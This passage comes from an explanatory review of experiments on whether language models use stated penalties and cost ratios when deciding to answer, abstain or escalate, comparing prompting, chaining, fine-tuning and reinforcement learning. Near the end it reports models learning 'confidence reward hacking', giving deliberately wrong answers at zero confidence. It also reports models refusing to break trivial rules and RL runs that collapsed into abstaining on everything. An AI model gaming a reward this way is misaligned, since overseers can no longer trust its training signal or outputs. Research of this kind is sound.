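Declining is worth 0, so the model decided to answer. If the confidence had been 85%, the same calculation would have given 0.85 − 1.20 = −0.35, and the model should have declined.

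Another response started from the same 95% confidence and the same payoffs. Without multiplying anything, it concluded that the penalty was large enough for the possible loss to outweigh the possible gain. Both responses reasoned about the cost step by step, but the one without a calculation reached the wrong conclusion. If the 95% was accurate, declining gave up 0.55 points on average.

In a single prompt, the reasoning may not mention the cost. The risk-informing prompt asked for reasoning followed by one letter, either an option or N for declining. A model can meet that request by reasoning about chemistry until it settles on an option, without ever stating a probability that it could multiply by the payoffs. The stepwise prompt requires a confidence level, but a model can write "90%" and then decide without using it.

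Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to identify which responses contained the calculation, after showing it three examples with a calculation and three without. On GPQA at +1/−8, 9% of stepwise responses contained one, compared with 50% of chained responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for nearly all of the stepwise cases, calculating in half of its responses, while the other models did so in 2% or fewer. So at least one 2024 model could combine all three skills in a single response, though not reliably. Its GPQA score improved from −2.885 with the baseline prompt to −1.756.

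The next table gives each model's results on GPQA. The second column is the share of chained responses at +1/−8 that contained an expected-value calculation.

| Model | Calculation | Baseline, +1/−8 | Chaining, +1/−8 | Baseline, +8/−1 | Chaining, +8/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | −3.336 | −0.054 | 0.444 | 0.442 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | −2.885 | −0.413 | 0.514 | 0.511 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | −2.957 | −2.127 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
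| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19% | −3.699 | −1.178 | 0.396 | 0.344 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% | −4.669 | −3.129 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | −4.391 | −0.969 | 0.320 | 0.140 |

GPT-4o mini gained more from chaining under the heavy penalty than any other model, yet it rarely did the calculation. At +8/−1, the fall from 0.320 to 0.140 means that it declined at least 45% of the questions it would have got right, even though a right answer gained eight points and a wrong one lost only one. Chaining seems to have made it decline more often under every payoff. That may explain the gain, because declining more often is enough to improve the score greatly on hard questions with a heavy penalty.

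GPT-4o, by contrast, lost almost nothing at +8/−1, so it must have answered nearly every question, and at +1/−8 it avoided nearly all of its losses. Its decisions followed the payoffs in both directions, which is the best evidence from this experiment that a stated cost can affect a model's decisions without any training.

The results at the two heavier penalties support this reading. On GPQA with chaining, GPT-4o scored −1.115 when each wrong answer lost 4 points and −0.054 when it lost 8. These scores imply that it answered at least 28% of the questions wrongly at the lower penalty and at most about 7% at the higher one, so it declined to answer far more often when the penalty was higher.

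Chaining got GPT-4o to do the calculation, but it still scored badly at a penalty of 4 because its stated confidence was too high. Its calibration error implies that this confidence averaged no more than 81%, which is close to the 80% threshold for a penalty of 4 and clearly below the 89% threshold for a penalty of 8. It was right only about half the time, so it should have declined most of the questions at both penalties.

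### Why separate calls might help

According to Wu and colleagues, chaining improves all three skills. Compared with the stepwise prompt, it increased accuracy in 13 of 18 model-dataset combinations, improved calibration in 12, and increased the share of responses with a calculation in all 18. The stepwise prompt and the chain contain the same tasks, so the gain must come from giving each task its own call.

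The gain most likely came from the decision call. Accuracy improved too little to explain much of it, by about one percentage point on GPQA. Better calibration can't be the main reason either, because on MedQA the average calibration error rose from 0.214 to 0.273 while the score improved from −0.600 to −0.162.

Separate calls also let the developer control what the model sees at each step. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of the confidence call, one that showed only the chosen letter and one that also showed the reasoning behind it. Including the reasoning made calibration worse, and the letter-only version led to a higher final score in 10 of 12 comparisons. Perhaps a model becomes too confident in an answer after reading an argument for it. If so, the stepwise prompt has a disadvantage, because the argument is always in the context when the model states its confidence and decides.

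### Models trained to reason

These results come from models that reason in writing only when a prompt asks them to. Wu and colleagues also used GPQA to test two early models with built-in reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from January 2025.

| Method | o3-mini, +1/−8 | o3-mini, +1/−4 | DeepSeek-R1, +1/−8 | DeepSeek-R1, +1/−4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.69 | −0.50 | −1.68 | −0.49 |
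| Risk-informing | −1.74 | −0.54 | −1.41 | −0.47 |
| Stepwise | −1.94 | −2.74 | −1.68 | −2.72 |
| Chaining | −0.52 | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.17 |

Both models lost much less than the six older ones because they were right more often, on about 70% of the questions. But o3-mini did slightly worse once the prompt stated the payoffs, and DeepSeek-R1 only slightly better. Chaining helped both of them a lot, and both still scored below zero. (The stepwise scores at +1/−4 are probably a processing error. Answering every question at random would score −2.75, and neither model was anywhere near guessing with the other prompts.)

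More recent tests don't show that training a model to reason solves the problem. In RiskEval, DeepSeek-V3.2's choices matched the rule slightly less often with thinking mode on than off. Moon tested OLMo 3 Think, an open model trained to reason, on 100 short factual questions. Excluding replies that ran out of space, which Moon counted as abstentions, the model abstained on 3% of the questions with no scoring rule, 18% at a threshold of 0.75 and 16% at 0.9. The version of OLMo 3 without this training abstained on about 70% of the same questions under the rule and lost far fewer points at the 0.9 threshold.

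Training for reasoning may even make models worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. On questions that can't be answered as posed, the reasoning models tended to do worse, and they wrote at length when they should have stopped. The prompts stated no costs, so this result is about how willing the models are to abstain rather than how they weigh a penalty.

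Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as Kalai and colleagues raised the stated threshold. These four reasoning models, all from the second half of 2025, are the strongest in any of these tests. Kalai and colleagues tested them at their default settings on 4,326 short factual questions.

The models responded too little to the stated penalty. At a threshold of 0.9 (a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer), their scores ranged from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to figures that Moon reproduces. A model that answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those right scores k(10a − 9). Because k can't exceed 1, even the best of these scores means that the model got less than 80% of its answers right, when the prompt called for at least 90%. Kalai and colleagues attribute the scores to overconfidence, but the scores don't show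 whether the models overrated their answers or applied the threshold loosely.

They also tried a form of prompt chaining on the same four models. The model answered each question twice, independently, and another call judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer was used. Otherwise, the model abstained. This beat the single prompt for every model at every penalty above zero. The chain never required a numerical confidence or an expected-value calculation, so chaining can also help by giving the model better evidence about whether it knows the answer.

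None of this shows how today's best models would behave if they had a long reasoning budget and had to turn a penalty into a threshold themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju combined extended thinking with a stated cost ratio, but they tested escalation rather than questions like these.

### Rules and worked examples in the prompt

If models don't derive the rule on their own, a prompt can supply more of it. At minimum, the prompt can state the objective. Kim and Jung's penalty-only instruction was to choose whatever maximised the expected score, but GPT-5-mini chose wrong options more often with it than with an explicit instruction to abstain. Wu and colleagues' risk-informing prompt also stated the goal of a high score, but it had little effect.

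Even when prompts stated the threshold itself, neither Moon's small models nor the four frontier models followed it closely. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Overconfidence would have produced too few abstentions, so GPT-4o either badly underrated its answers or was reacting to the mention of a threshold.

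Moon also tried to make the comparison explicit for the released version of OLMo 3, at a threshold of 0.75. One prompt stated the threshold and told the model to write down, before answering or declining, the probability that its answer would be correct. Another placed eight worked examples before the question, each answered if the estimated probability exceeded the threshold and declined otherwise. A third only added the line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

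The best of the three did about as well as a version of the model that Moon fine-tuned for this task, and that version did no better than always abstaining. This result comes from one small model at one threshold, so it is weak evidence against worked examples in general. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same two demonstrations in all of its threshold prompts, so comparing those prompts can't isolate what the demonstrations contribute.

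Moon's eight examples were also limited because they all used the same threshold as the question that followed. They showed the model which questions to decline at 0.75, but not how the decision depends on the cost. To show that, they would have to include the same question at two thresholds, answered at the lower one and declined at the higher.

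## What happens when prompting and fine-tuning are tested on the same task?

Most of the experiments described so far vary only the prompt. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning requires the same model, similar cases and the same standard for the right decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju come close to this in *Act or Escalate?*. They prompted Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba, to take a stated cost into account, and then fine-tuned it to do so. With the best prompt, 78.8% of its decisions were right, and after fine-tuning nearly all of them were. But prompting may have been at an unfair disadvantage, because none of the prompts explained the calculation. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) included prompts that did in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, and found a much smaller gap between prompting and fine-tuning for the same model.

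### Predicting what people decided

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju built their cases from five public datasets of human decisions. They cover hotel bookings, film ratings from MovieLens, Wikipedia comments that people had checked for toxicity, loan applications to LendingClub, and the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The model reads a short description of each case and predicts one of two outcomes.

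A hotel description gives the arrival date, the length of the stay, the number of guests and any special requests, and the model predicts whether the guest will keep the booking. A film case lists some of a person's ratings, such as 3 out of 5 for *Forrest Gump*, and the model predicts which of two other films that person preferred.

The test has two turns. The model makes its prediction in the first, then considers that prediction in the second and decides whether to act on it or escalate. This gives the decision its own turn, much as in the prompt chains that helped Wu and colleagues' models.

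The prompt can also supply a value for p, the accuracy signal, such as the 85% accuracy of a simple rule based on one feature of the application. But a model that predicts something different from the rule may have a different chance of being right.

### Where models escalate by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this signal to find the implicit thresholds of eight models, two from each of four companies: Alibaba (Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B), OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano), Meta (Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick) and Mistral (Mistral Small 24B and Mixtral 8x7B).

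The implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%. A threshold of 53% would be right if a mistake cost 2.1 times as much as an escalation. A threshold above 100% is wrong for any cost ratio, because the model would act less than half the time at any stated accuracy. With R = 4, the correct threshold is 75%.

Neither the size of a model nor its architecture predicted its threshold. The two Qwen models' thresholds differed by 25 percentage points and the two GPT-5 models' by 38. As an example of a 25-point gap, a model with a threshold of 60% behaves as if a mistake costs 2.5 times as much as an escalation, while a model with a threshold of 85% behaves as if it costs 6.7 times as much. When the stated accuracy is 75%, the first model acts and the second escalates. A company that replaced the first with the second could send far more cases to its staff without changing its instructions.

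When asked to estimate their own accuracy, the models also differed, with average estimates from 76% to 97%. In some families, the smaller and larger models erred in opposite directions. When the prompt contains no accuracy signal, the escalation rate depends on both the self-estimate and the threshold. An overconfident model with a strict threshold may escalate about as often as a well-calibrated model with a looser one, so the rate alone isn't enough to detect the overconfidence or the strict threshold.

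All six models tested on the Moral Machine cases escalated often, at rates from 68% to 100%. (Content filters prevented testing of the two GPT-5 models.) Removing the accuracy signal changed the rate by 3 percentage points or less for five of the six. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognised the uncertainty of ethical dilemmas. The models' low accuracy also justified escalating. Even with the signal, they predicted people's choices correctly only 61% to 70% of the time, so judging by average accuracy, all six should have escalated at R = 4. But the signal's small effect suggests that they were responding to the subject more than to their chance of being right. Without the signal, Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy fell from 65% to 40%, yet it escalated slightly less often.

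### Stating the cost at one ratio

For the prompting experiment, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set R at 4 and tested stating the cost in the prompt and turning on extended thinking, separately and together. The table shows the share of decisions that matched the threshold rule.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
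| Cost stated and extended thinking | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The baseline prompt gives no cost, so the model can't infer that R is 4. Its baseline score only measures how well its default threshold happens to suit that ratio.

Stating the cost and giving the model room to work each made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B's score on their own, but together they raised it by nearly 17 points. This is what one would expect if the model could do the calculation but only did it when it had both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju generalise from this pattern, writing in their introduction that stating the cost has no effect on its own.

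That claim doesn't fit GPT-5-mini. Stating the cost without extended thinking raised its score by 11.1 points, and extended thinking without a stated cost raised it by 8.5. Using both raised it by 22.4 points, close to the 19.6-point sum of the separate gains, so there is little sign that either needed the other to work.

The runs with extended thinking used only 50 scenarios. If two independent samples of 50 produced scores of 62% and 79%, the difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. The improvement in Qwen3.5-9B is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The difference between 19.6 and 22.4 points for GPT-5-mini is too small to distinguish from chance.

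DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe the combination of thinking and a stated cost as near-optimal. This is generous, since Qwen3.5-9B still made the wrong choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight. The scores also count every wrong decision equally, so they don't show how many errors were close calls.

### Training on the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on responses that all followed one template. Each response contained the written-out comparison of R(1 − p) with 1 and ended with the decision.

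One of the loan applicants in their data wanted $12,000 for debt consolidation, had been employed for five years, and had a debt-to-income ratio of 14.3% and a credit score of 712. Suppose the model predicts approval, the accuracy signal is 85% and R is 10. The error rate is 15%, so the target response would calculate

10 × 0.15 = 1.5.

Because 1.5 is more than 1, the response ends by escalating. If the prompt set R at 4, the product would be 0.6 and the response would end by acting on the prediction. Neither calculation uses the applicant's credit score or debt, because the accuracy signal is the only information about the case that the rule requires.

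DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the model on three of the datasets (hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments), using several wordings and cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50. They left out the film ratings to test the model on a subject it had not been trained on. The test had 300 decisions per dataset, 50 at each cost ratio, and they repeated it with costs in dollars and with a different wording.

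The fine-tuned model made every decision correctly in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and wording, including all three for film ratings. The exception was hotel bookings with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3%. That score would mean five errors in 300 decisions, but the text reports only one, so this combination may have been tested on only 60 decisions.

### Removing the accuracy signal

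DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy signal from the prompt to test whether the fine-tuned model was using it. The share of correct decisions fell from 100% to 84.7% for hotel bookings and 84.0% for loans. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

This result confirms that the model uses the signal when there is one. It also shows how much of the test a model can pass without the signal. The next table gives the calculation for a hypothetical accuracy of 80%.

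| Cost ratio R | Correct threshold | R × 0.20 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.4 | Act |
| 4 | 75% | 0.8 | Act |
| 8 | 87.5% | 1.6 | Escalate |
| 10 | 90% | 2.0 | Escalate |
| 20 | 95% | 4.0 | Escalate |
| 50 | 98% | 10.0 | Escalate |

Any invented accuracy between 75% and 85% leads to the same six decisions (at exactly 75%, the two options tie when R is 4). The model was therefore doing little more than acting at the two lowest ratios and escalating at the four highest, regardless of the case, which was enough to score about 84%. The fine-tuned model's near-perfect scores are still far better, but 84% is a better baseline for them than the 50% expected from guessing.

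The invented figures reduced accuracy most at R = 4, where it fell to between 48% and 68%. The model acted on almost everything at that ratio, so it was wrong whenever the true accuracy was below 75%. It performed about as well there as Qwen3.5-9B did before any training. This failure would be hard to notice in practice because the response contains a plausible percentage and a correct multiplication.

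### Is it a fair comparison?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested only the fine-tuned model at several cost ratios, so the overall scores for prompting and fine-tuning aren't directly comparable. But the fine-tuned model made no errors with the original wording, so it must have been right on every case at R = 4, which allows a closer comparison. At that ratio, Qwen3.5-9B scored 78.8% with the best prompt and 100% after fine-tuning.

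A bigger problem is that the two methods didn't receive the same information. Every training response showed the model how to combine the accuracy with the cost ratio, but no prompt did. A prompt could have included the sentence "Multiply the error rate by R and escalate if the result is above 1." Because no such prompt was tested, the 21-point gain could come from changing the model's weights or simply from telling the model the method.

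They also fine-tuned only Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5-mini did better with the same prompts, so training might add less to a stronger model. They call supervision on the reasoning critical but report no run trained on decisions alone, so their experiment doesn't test that claim either.

### Prompts that explain the method

Yamin and colleagues fill both gaps, with a slightly different kind of decision. Their models choose between acting and holding back, and either can be a mistake. If acting is right with probability p, a needless action costs a, and a missed one costs b, then comparing the expected costs as before shows that acting is better when

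p > a/(a + b).

Escalation has the same structure. Escalating a correct prediction wastes 1, and acting on a wrong one costs R − 1 more than escalating it. Setting b = 1 and a = R − 1 gives the threshold of 1 − 1/R. Yamin and colleagues used five pairs of costs with thresholds of about 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, which correspond to cost ratios (R) between 1.1 and 11.

One case is a university student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If the model estimates a 15% chance, offering support costs 0.85 × 100 = 85 on average, and withholding it costs 0.15 × 1,000 = 150. The model should therefore offer support, even though it thinks the student will probably stay.

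They wrote 200 such cases from 20 datasets and described the payoffs of each in eight ways. Some prompts offer an intervention or an insurance policy, and others offer a bet, a contract or a choice between a flat fee and a payment that depends on the outcome. Two of the eight descriptions give only the relative size of the costs or rewards. None states the threshold. The models were three versions of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Qwen3.5, each with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The Qwen models ran with thinking mode off.

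In these prompts, the model has to estimate the probability p itself. It first does this five times from the evidence alone. A new conversation then adds the payoffs to the same evidence, and the model gives both a probability and a decision. Yamin and colleagues count the decision as an error if it contradicts the probability in the same response. A model with a poor estimate can therefore still score perfectly if it applies the payoffs to that estimate correctly.

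The comparison covered three prompts. The direct prompt requests only the probability and the decision. The second instructs the model to reason step by step and calculate the expected value of each option. The third adds two worked examples to those instructions. In one example, the probability is 20%, the first option loses 50 for certain, and the second loses 300 if the event occurs. The second option's expected loss is 60, so the model should choose the first.

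The training responses also came in two versions: one gave only the probability and decision, while the other included the written reasoning and calculation used to reach them. Both used the model's own average estimate as the probability, so the training taught the models to act on their estimates rather than improve them. The table gives the share of decisions that contradicted the model's stated probability.

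| Method | Models | Decision errors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | All six | 25–50% |
| Step-by-step prompts, with or without examples | The three weaker models | 15–50% |
| Step-by-step prompt | Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | 5–8% |
| Trained with reasoning, familiar payoff descriptions | Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.5-4B and 9B | Under 2% |

Asking for the calculation made a large difference to the stronger models. Without training, Qwen3.5-9B applied its own estimate correctly at least 92% of the time, and fine-tuning could improve on that by only a few points. This result isn't directly comparable with the 78.8% that the same model scored in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test, which used different cases and supplied the probability. But it makes it likely that putting the formula in their prompt would have closed much of the gap they found between prompting and training. Instructions and examples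 were often not enough for the weaker models, and training with reasoning cut their errors several-fold.

The small remaining advantage of training also depended on how familiar the payoffs were. Yamin and colleagues grouped their eight descriptions into four pairs and trained separate versions of each model with one pair missing, such as the bet and the contract. On the missing pair, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B made more errors after training with reasoning than they had with the step-by-step prompt before training. A developer who fine-tuned one of these models on insurance decisions could therefore make it worse at decisions about bets. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's held-out test changed the subject to films but kept the choice between acting and escalating, which is probably an easier kind of transfer.

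Mentioning payoffs can distort the model's probability estimate, a problem that doesn't arise when the prompt supplies p. Before training, mentioning them shifted the models' stated probabilities by 10 to 27 points beyond what random variation would explain, even though the evidence was the same. Stated confidence hardly moved in RiskEval, but RiskEval compared different penalties and had no condition without one. Decision-only training reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. For Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the step-by-step prompt alone kept the estimates about as stable as training with reasoning did.

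### Does the training need to include reasoning?

Yamin and colleagues tested decision-only training, the comparison that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju lacked. It lowered the error rate of all six models compared with the direct prompt, on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects and payoffs. Training responses therefore do not need to include reasoning for models to improve.

Training with reasoning seems to help a good deal, producing fewer errors than training on decisions alone in almost every comparison. With an unfamiliar pair of payoff descriptions, decision-only training still left between 16% and 43% of decisions wrong. A model that answers immediately has to calculate without writing anything down, whereas one trained with reasoning can spread the calculation over several lines. The comparison therefore combines the effect of better training examples with the effect of more room to calculate.

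Training only on decisions may also suppress a model's reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that have to decide whether to intervene, and finds that fine-tuning on the decision alone had this effect, though it improved the choices the models made without thinking. A second method kept the model's own reasoning in the training examples but trained the model only on the final decision. This preserved the reasoning but didn't improve decisions in difficult cases. The examples came only from cases in which the model had already reasoned correctly to the right decision, so it could learn little from them about the cases it got wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoided this problem by generating the reasoning from the formula, which gives a correct response even for cases the model would have failed.

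An earlier experiment by the same two researchers and a colleague casts some doubt on the value of explanations. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked models and 303 people whether to break a rule in everyday situations. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest bag costs $10.01. About 92% of people bought it, while most models refused. The prompts didn't state the cost of wrongly breaking the rule or wrongly following it, so the experiment tests whether models agree with human judgement, not whether they use a stated cost.

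Step-by-step prompting helped only slightly, reducing the average gap between GPT-4o mini's refusal rate and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Fine-tuning helped more. DiSorbo and colleagues tried it both with bare yes-or-no answers and with people's explanations.

| Model | Gap before training | Trained on answers | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 points | 29.3 points | 15.9 points |
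| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 points | 16.2 points | 21.9 points |

GPT-4o did much better with explanations than with bare answers, even though it received only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 bare answers. The two GPT-4o results cover slightly different sets of scenarios because OpenAI's system rejected some of the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with bare answers. The abstract nevertheless calls explanations critical for alignment, which only the GPT-4o result supports.

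The order of the answer and the explanation may matter. In these training examples, the "yes" or "no" came first, so a model trained on them would give its answer before writing any reasons that could affect it. In *Act or Escalate?*, the calculation comes before the decision and can determine it. The mixed results for explanations are therefore weak evidence against training a model to calculate first, and the direct comparison by Yamin and colleagues deserves more weight.

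### Noticing that a number is missing

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B made up an accuracy when the prompt didn't contain one. Yamin and colleagues tested whether training can teach a model to notice a missing number, in their case a cost. In half of the prompts, they replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, for example that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to say which cost was missing and make no decision.

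With the direct prompt, the untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Decision-only training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. Training with reasoning was never better than decision-only training and often worse, with scores between 59% and 93%.

The improvement came with worse decisions. When both costs were present, the models with decision-only training for this task still contradicted their own estimates 12% to 27% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore used two fine-tuned versions of each model. The first checked whether both costs were present and, if so, passed the case to the second, which had learned only to calculate and decide. For five of the six models, this method was the most accurate and handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish. The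 same approach might stop a model from inventing an accuracy figure, but neither team trained a model to recognise that the probability was missing.

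## Can reinforcement learning teach a model to follow a penalty that varies?

Supervised fine-tuning needs the right decision for each training example. Reinforcement learning (RL) only needs a way to score what the model does, so a developer can include the penalty for a mistake in the score. What the model learns depends on whether that penalty changes during training and whether the prompt states it. Few researchers have varied the penalty. In three experiments that varied it, the number stated in the prompt had no effect on one model's decisions, a weak effect on another's, and a clear effect in the most recent experiment, although the prompts there stated a confidence threshold instead of a penalty.

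### A fixed penalty teaches one threshold

Suppose the reward throughout training is 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points by answering, so training makes answering more likely.

If a user asks the same question and states a penalty of 10, answering is worth 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = −1.2 points on average, so the model should abstain. But its training never rewarded it for using a stated penalty. Even if the training prompts had mentioned a penalty of 10 while the reward still deducted only 1 point, a model that abstained on such a question because of the stated penalty would have scored 0.6 points less on average than one that ignored it and answered.

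Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, r, between training runs. The decision threshold is then (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They prompted the models to answer only if certain, without mentioning points. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

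| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, same option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

Both models abstained more when the reward for abstaining in training was higher. It is less clear that their decisions improved. When that reward was 0.3, the trained Qwen model scored 0.50 points per question, and the untrained one would have scored 0.40. At the other three settings, the untrained model would have scored higher than the trained one under the reward used in training. The test set had only about 100 questions, so gaps of this size could be due to chance.

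On open-ended mathematics problems, RL alone didn't teach Granite to abstain. RL makes some of a model's existing responses more likely, and the untrained model had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases. Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it first on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After RL, the fine-tuned model declined 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, about half as many as the untrained model. But the random examples hadn't taught it which problems to decline. Only 57% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 66% for the version that skipped fine-tuning and answered everything.

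Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report the clearest fixed-penalty results in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They used hard competition problems from the MATH dataset to train a separate version of Qwen3.5-4B for each of five penalties, then tested each version on 2,538 other problems.

| Training penalty λ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
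| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and cost less than one percentage point of right ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 cost 19 points of right answers to remove 2.5 points of wrong ones. That looks wasteful, but it is roughly what the rule recommends. About 88% of the answers that disappeared were right, and 88% is high enough to justify answering at a penalty of 5 but not at 10. (This compares two separately trained models, so it is only approximate, and the step from 1 to 2 fits the rule less well.)

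Mohamadi and colleagues also rescored each version's answers under other penalties. At a penalty of 10, the version trained with a penalty of 1 averaged 0.233 points per problem, and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.392. A developer could keep all five versions and choose the one whose penalty matches how bad a mistake would be, but the model itself still wouldn't be adjusting to the penalty.

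### When abstaining takes over

Granite abstained on every question when abstaining earned 0.3 points, but this failure barely lowered its reward. The version trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining still answered about a fifth of the questions, and its choices would have earned 0.32 points per question under the 0.3 reward. Never answering earned 0.30, so training rewarded Granite very little for being selective.

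Mohamadi and colleagues saw a worse collapse with logic puzzles in which the model must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. A version of Qwen3-1.7B trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on all of them and earned nothing. The version trained with a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.559 points per puzzle even with 20 points deducted for each mistake. The model could therefore have learned a much better policy, but training at the higher penalty did not produce it.

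This is probably because the model gets many puzzles wrong early in training, so a heavy penalty makes abstaining the best choice before it has learned to solve them. If it then abstains in every sampled attempt at a puzzle, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the training algorithm has no difference to learn from. The version with a penalty of 10 nearly got stuck this way, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles about a quarter of the way through training before the rate fell back to about 10%.

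### Rewarding accurate confidence

A second design asks the model for an answer and a confidence, and rewards the model for getting both right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues use the reward

c − (q − c)²,

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

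p² − (q − p)².

The average reward is highest when q, the model's stated chance of being right, equals p, its true chance. If p is 80%, the average reward is 0.64 for stating 80% and about 0.60 for stating 99%. Answers that are more likely to be right also get a higher average reward, so the model should give its best answer and report its true chance of being right.

This reward does not include the penalty for a mistake. A model that states 80% gets the same reward whether a mistake loses 1 point or 10. Someone still has to compare the 80% with the threshold, which is 50% in the first case and 91% in the second. This training can therefore improve the estimate of p, but it does not change the decision rule.

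Training with the confidence reward does improve the model's estimate of whether it is right. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from several passages, after removing some of the passages that the answers depended on. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ordinary RL, which rewards only right answers, left an error of 0.37, and the confidence reward cut it to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other datasets, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary RL and 0.21 after training with the confidence reward. An average gap of 21 points is still too large for a 90% confidence threshold to be reliable on an unfamiliar subject.

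The first term of the reward is essential because, without it, an honest answer with an 80% chance of being right would score −0.16 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They compared several reward functions on question-answering and mathematics datasets, and found that models do learn to hack the reward in this way on some questions when it allows them to. They also designed rewards that resist this hacking but penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models tended to lean in the intended direction. A reward that favours underconfidence might suit a setting where mistakes have serious consequences, but the model would be equally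 cautious with a user for whom mistakes matter little.

This design is closely related to varying penalties. Suppose a rule outside the model submits the answer only if q is at least some threshold t, then awards 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Averaged over every t from 0 to 1, the score is q − q²/2 if the answer is right and −q²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these scores gives exactly the reward Damani and colleagues use, as He and colleagues prove. Tan and colleagues show that honest confidence remains the best policy when some thresholds have more weight than others, provided all have some weight. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea, setting several limits on the error rate and finding the confidence threshold that meets each one. It then rewards right answers for having confidence above the threshold and wrong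 answers for having confidence below it. In all of these schemes the threshold varies, but a rule outside the model applies it.

### Varying the penalty

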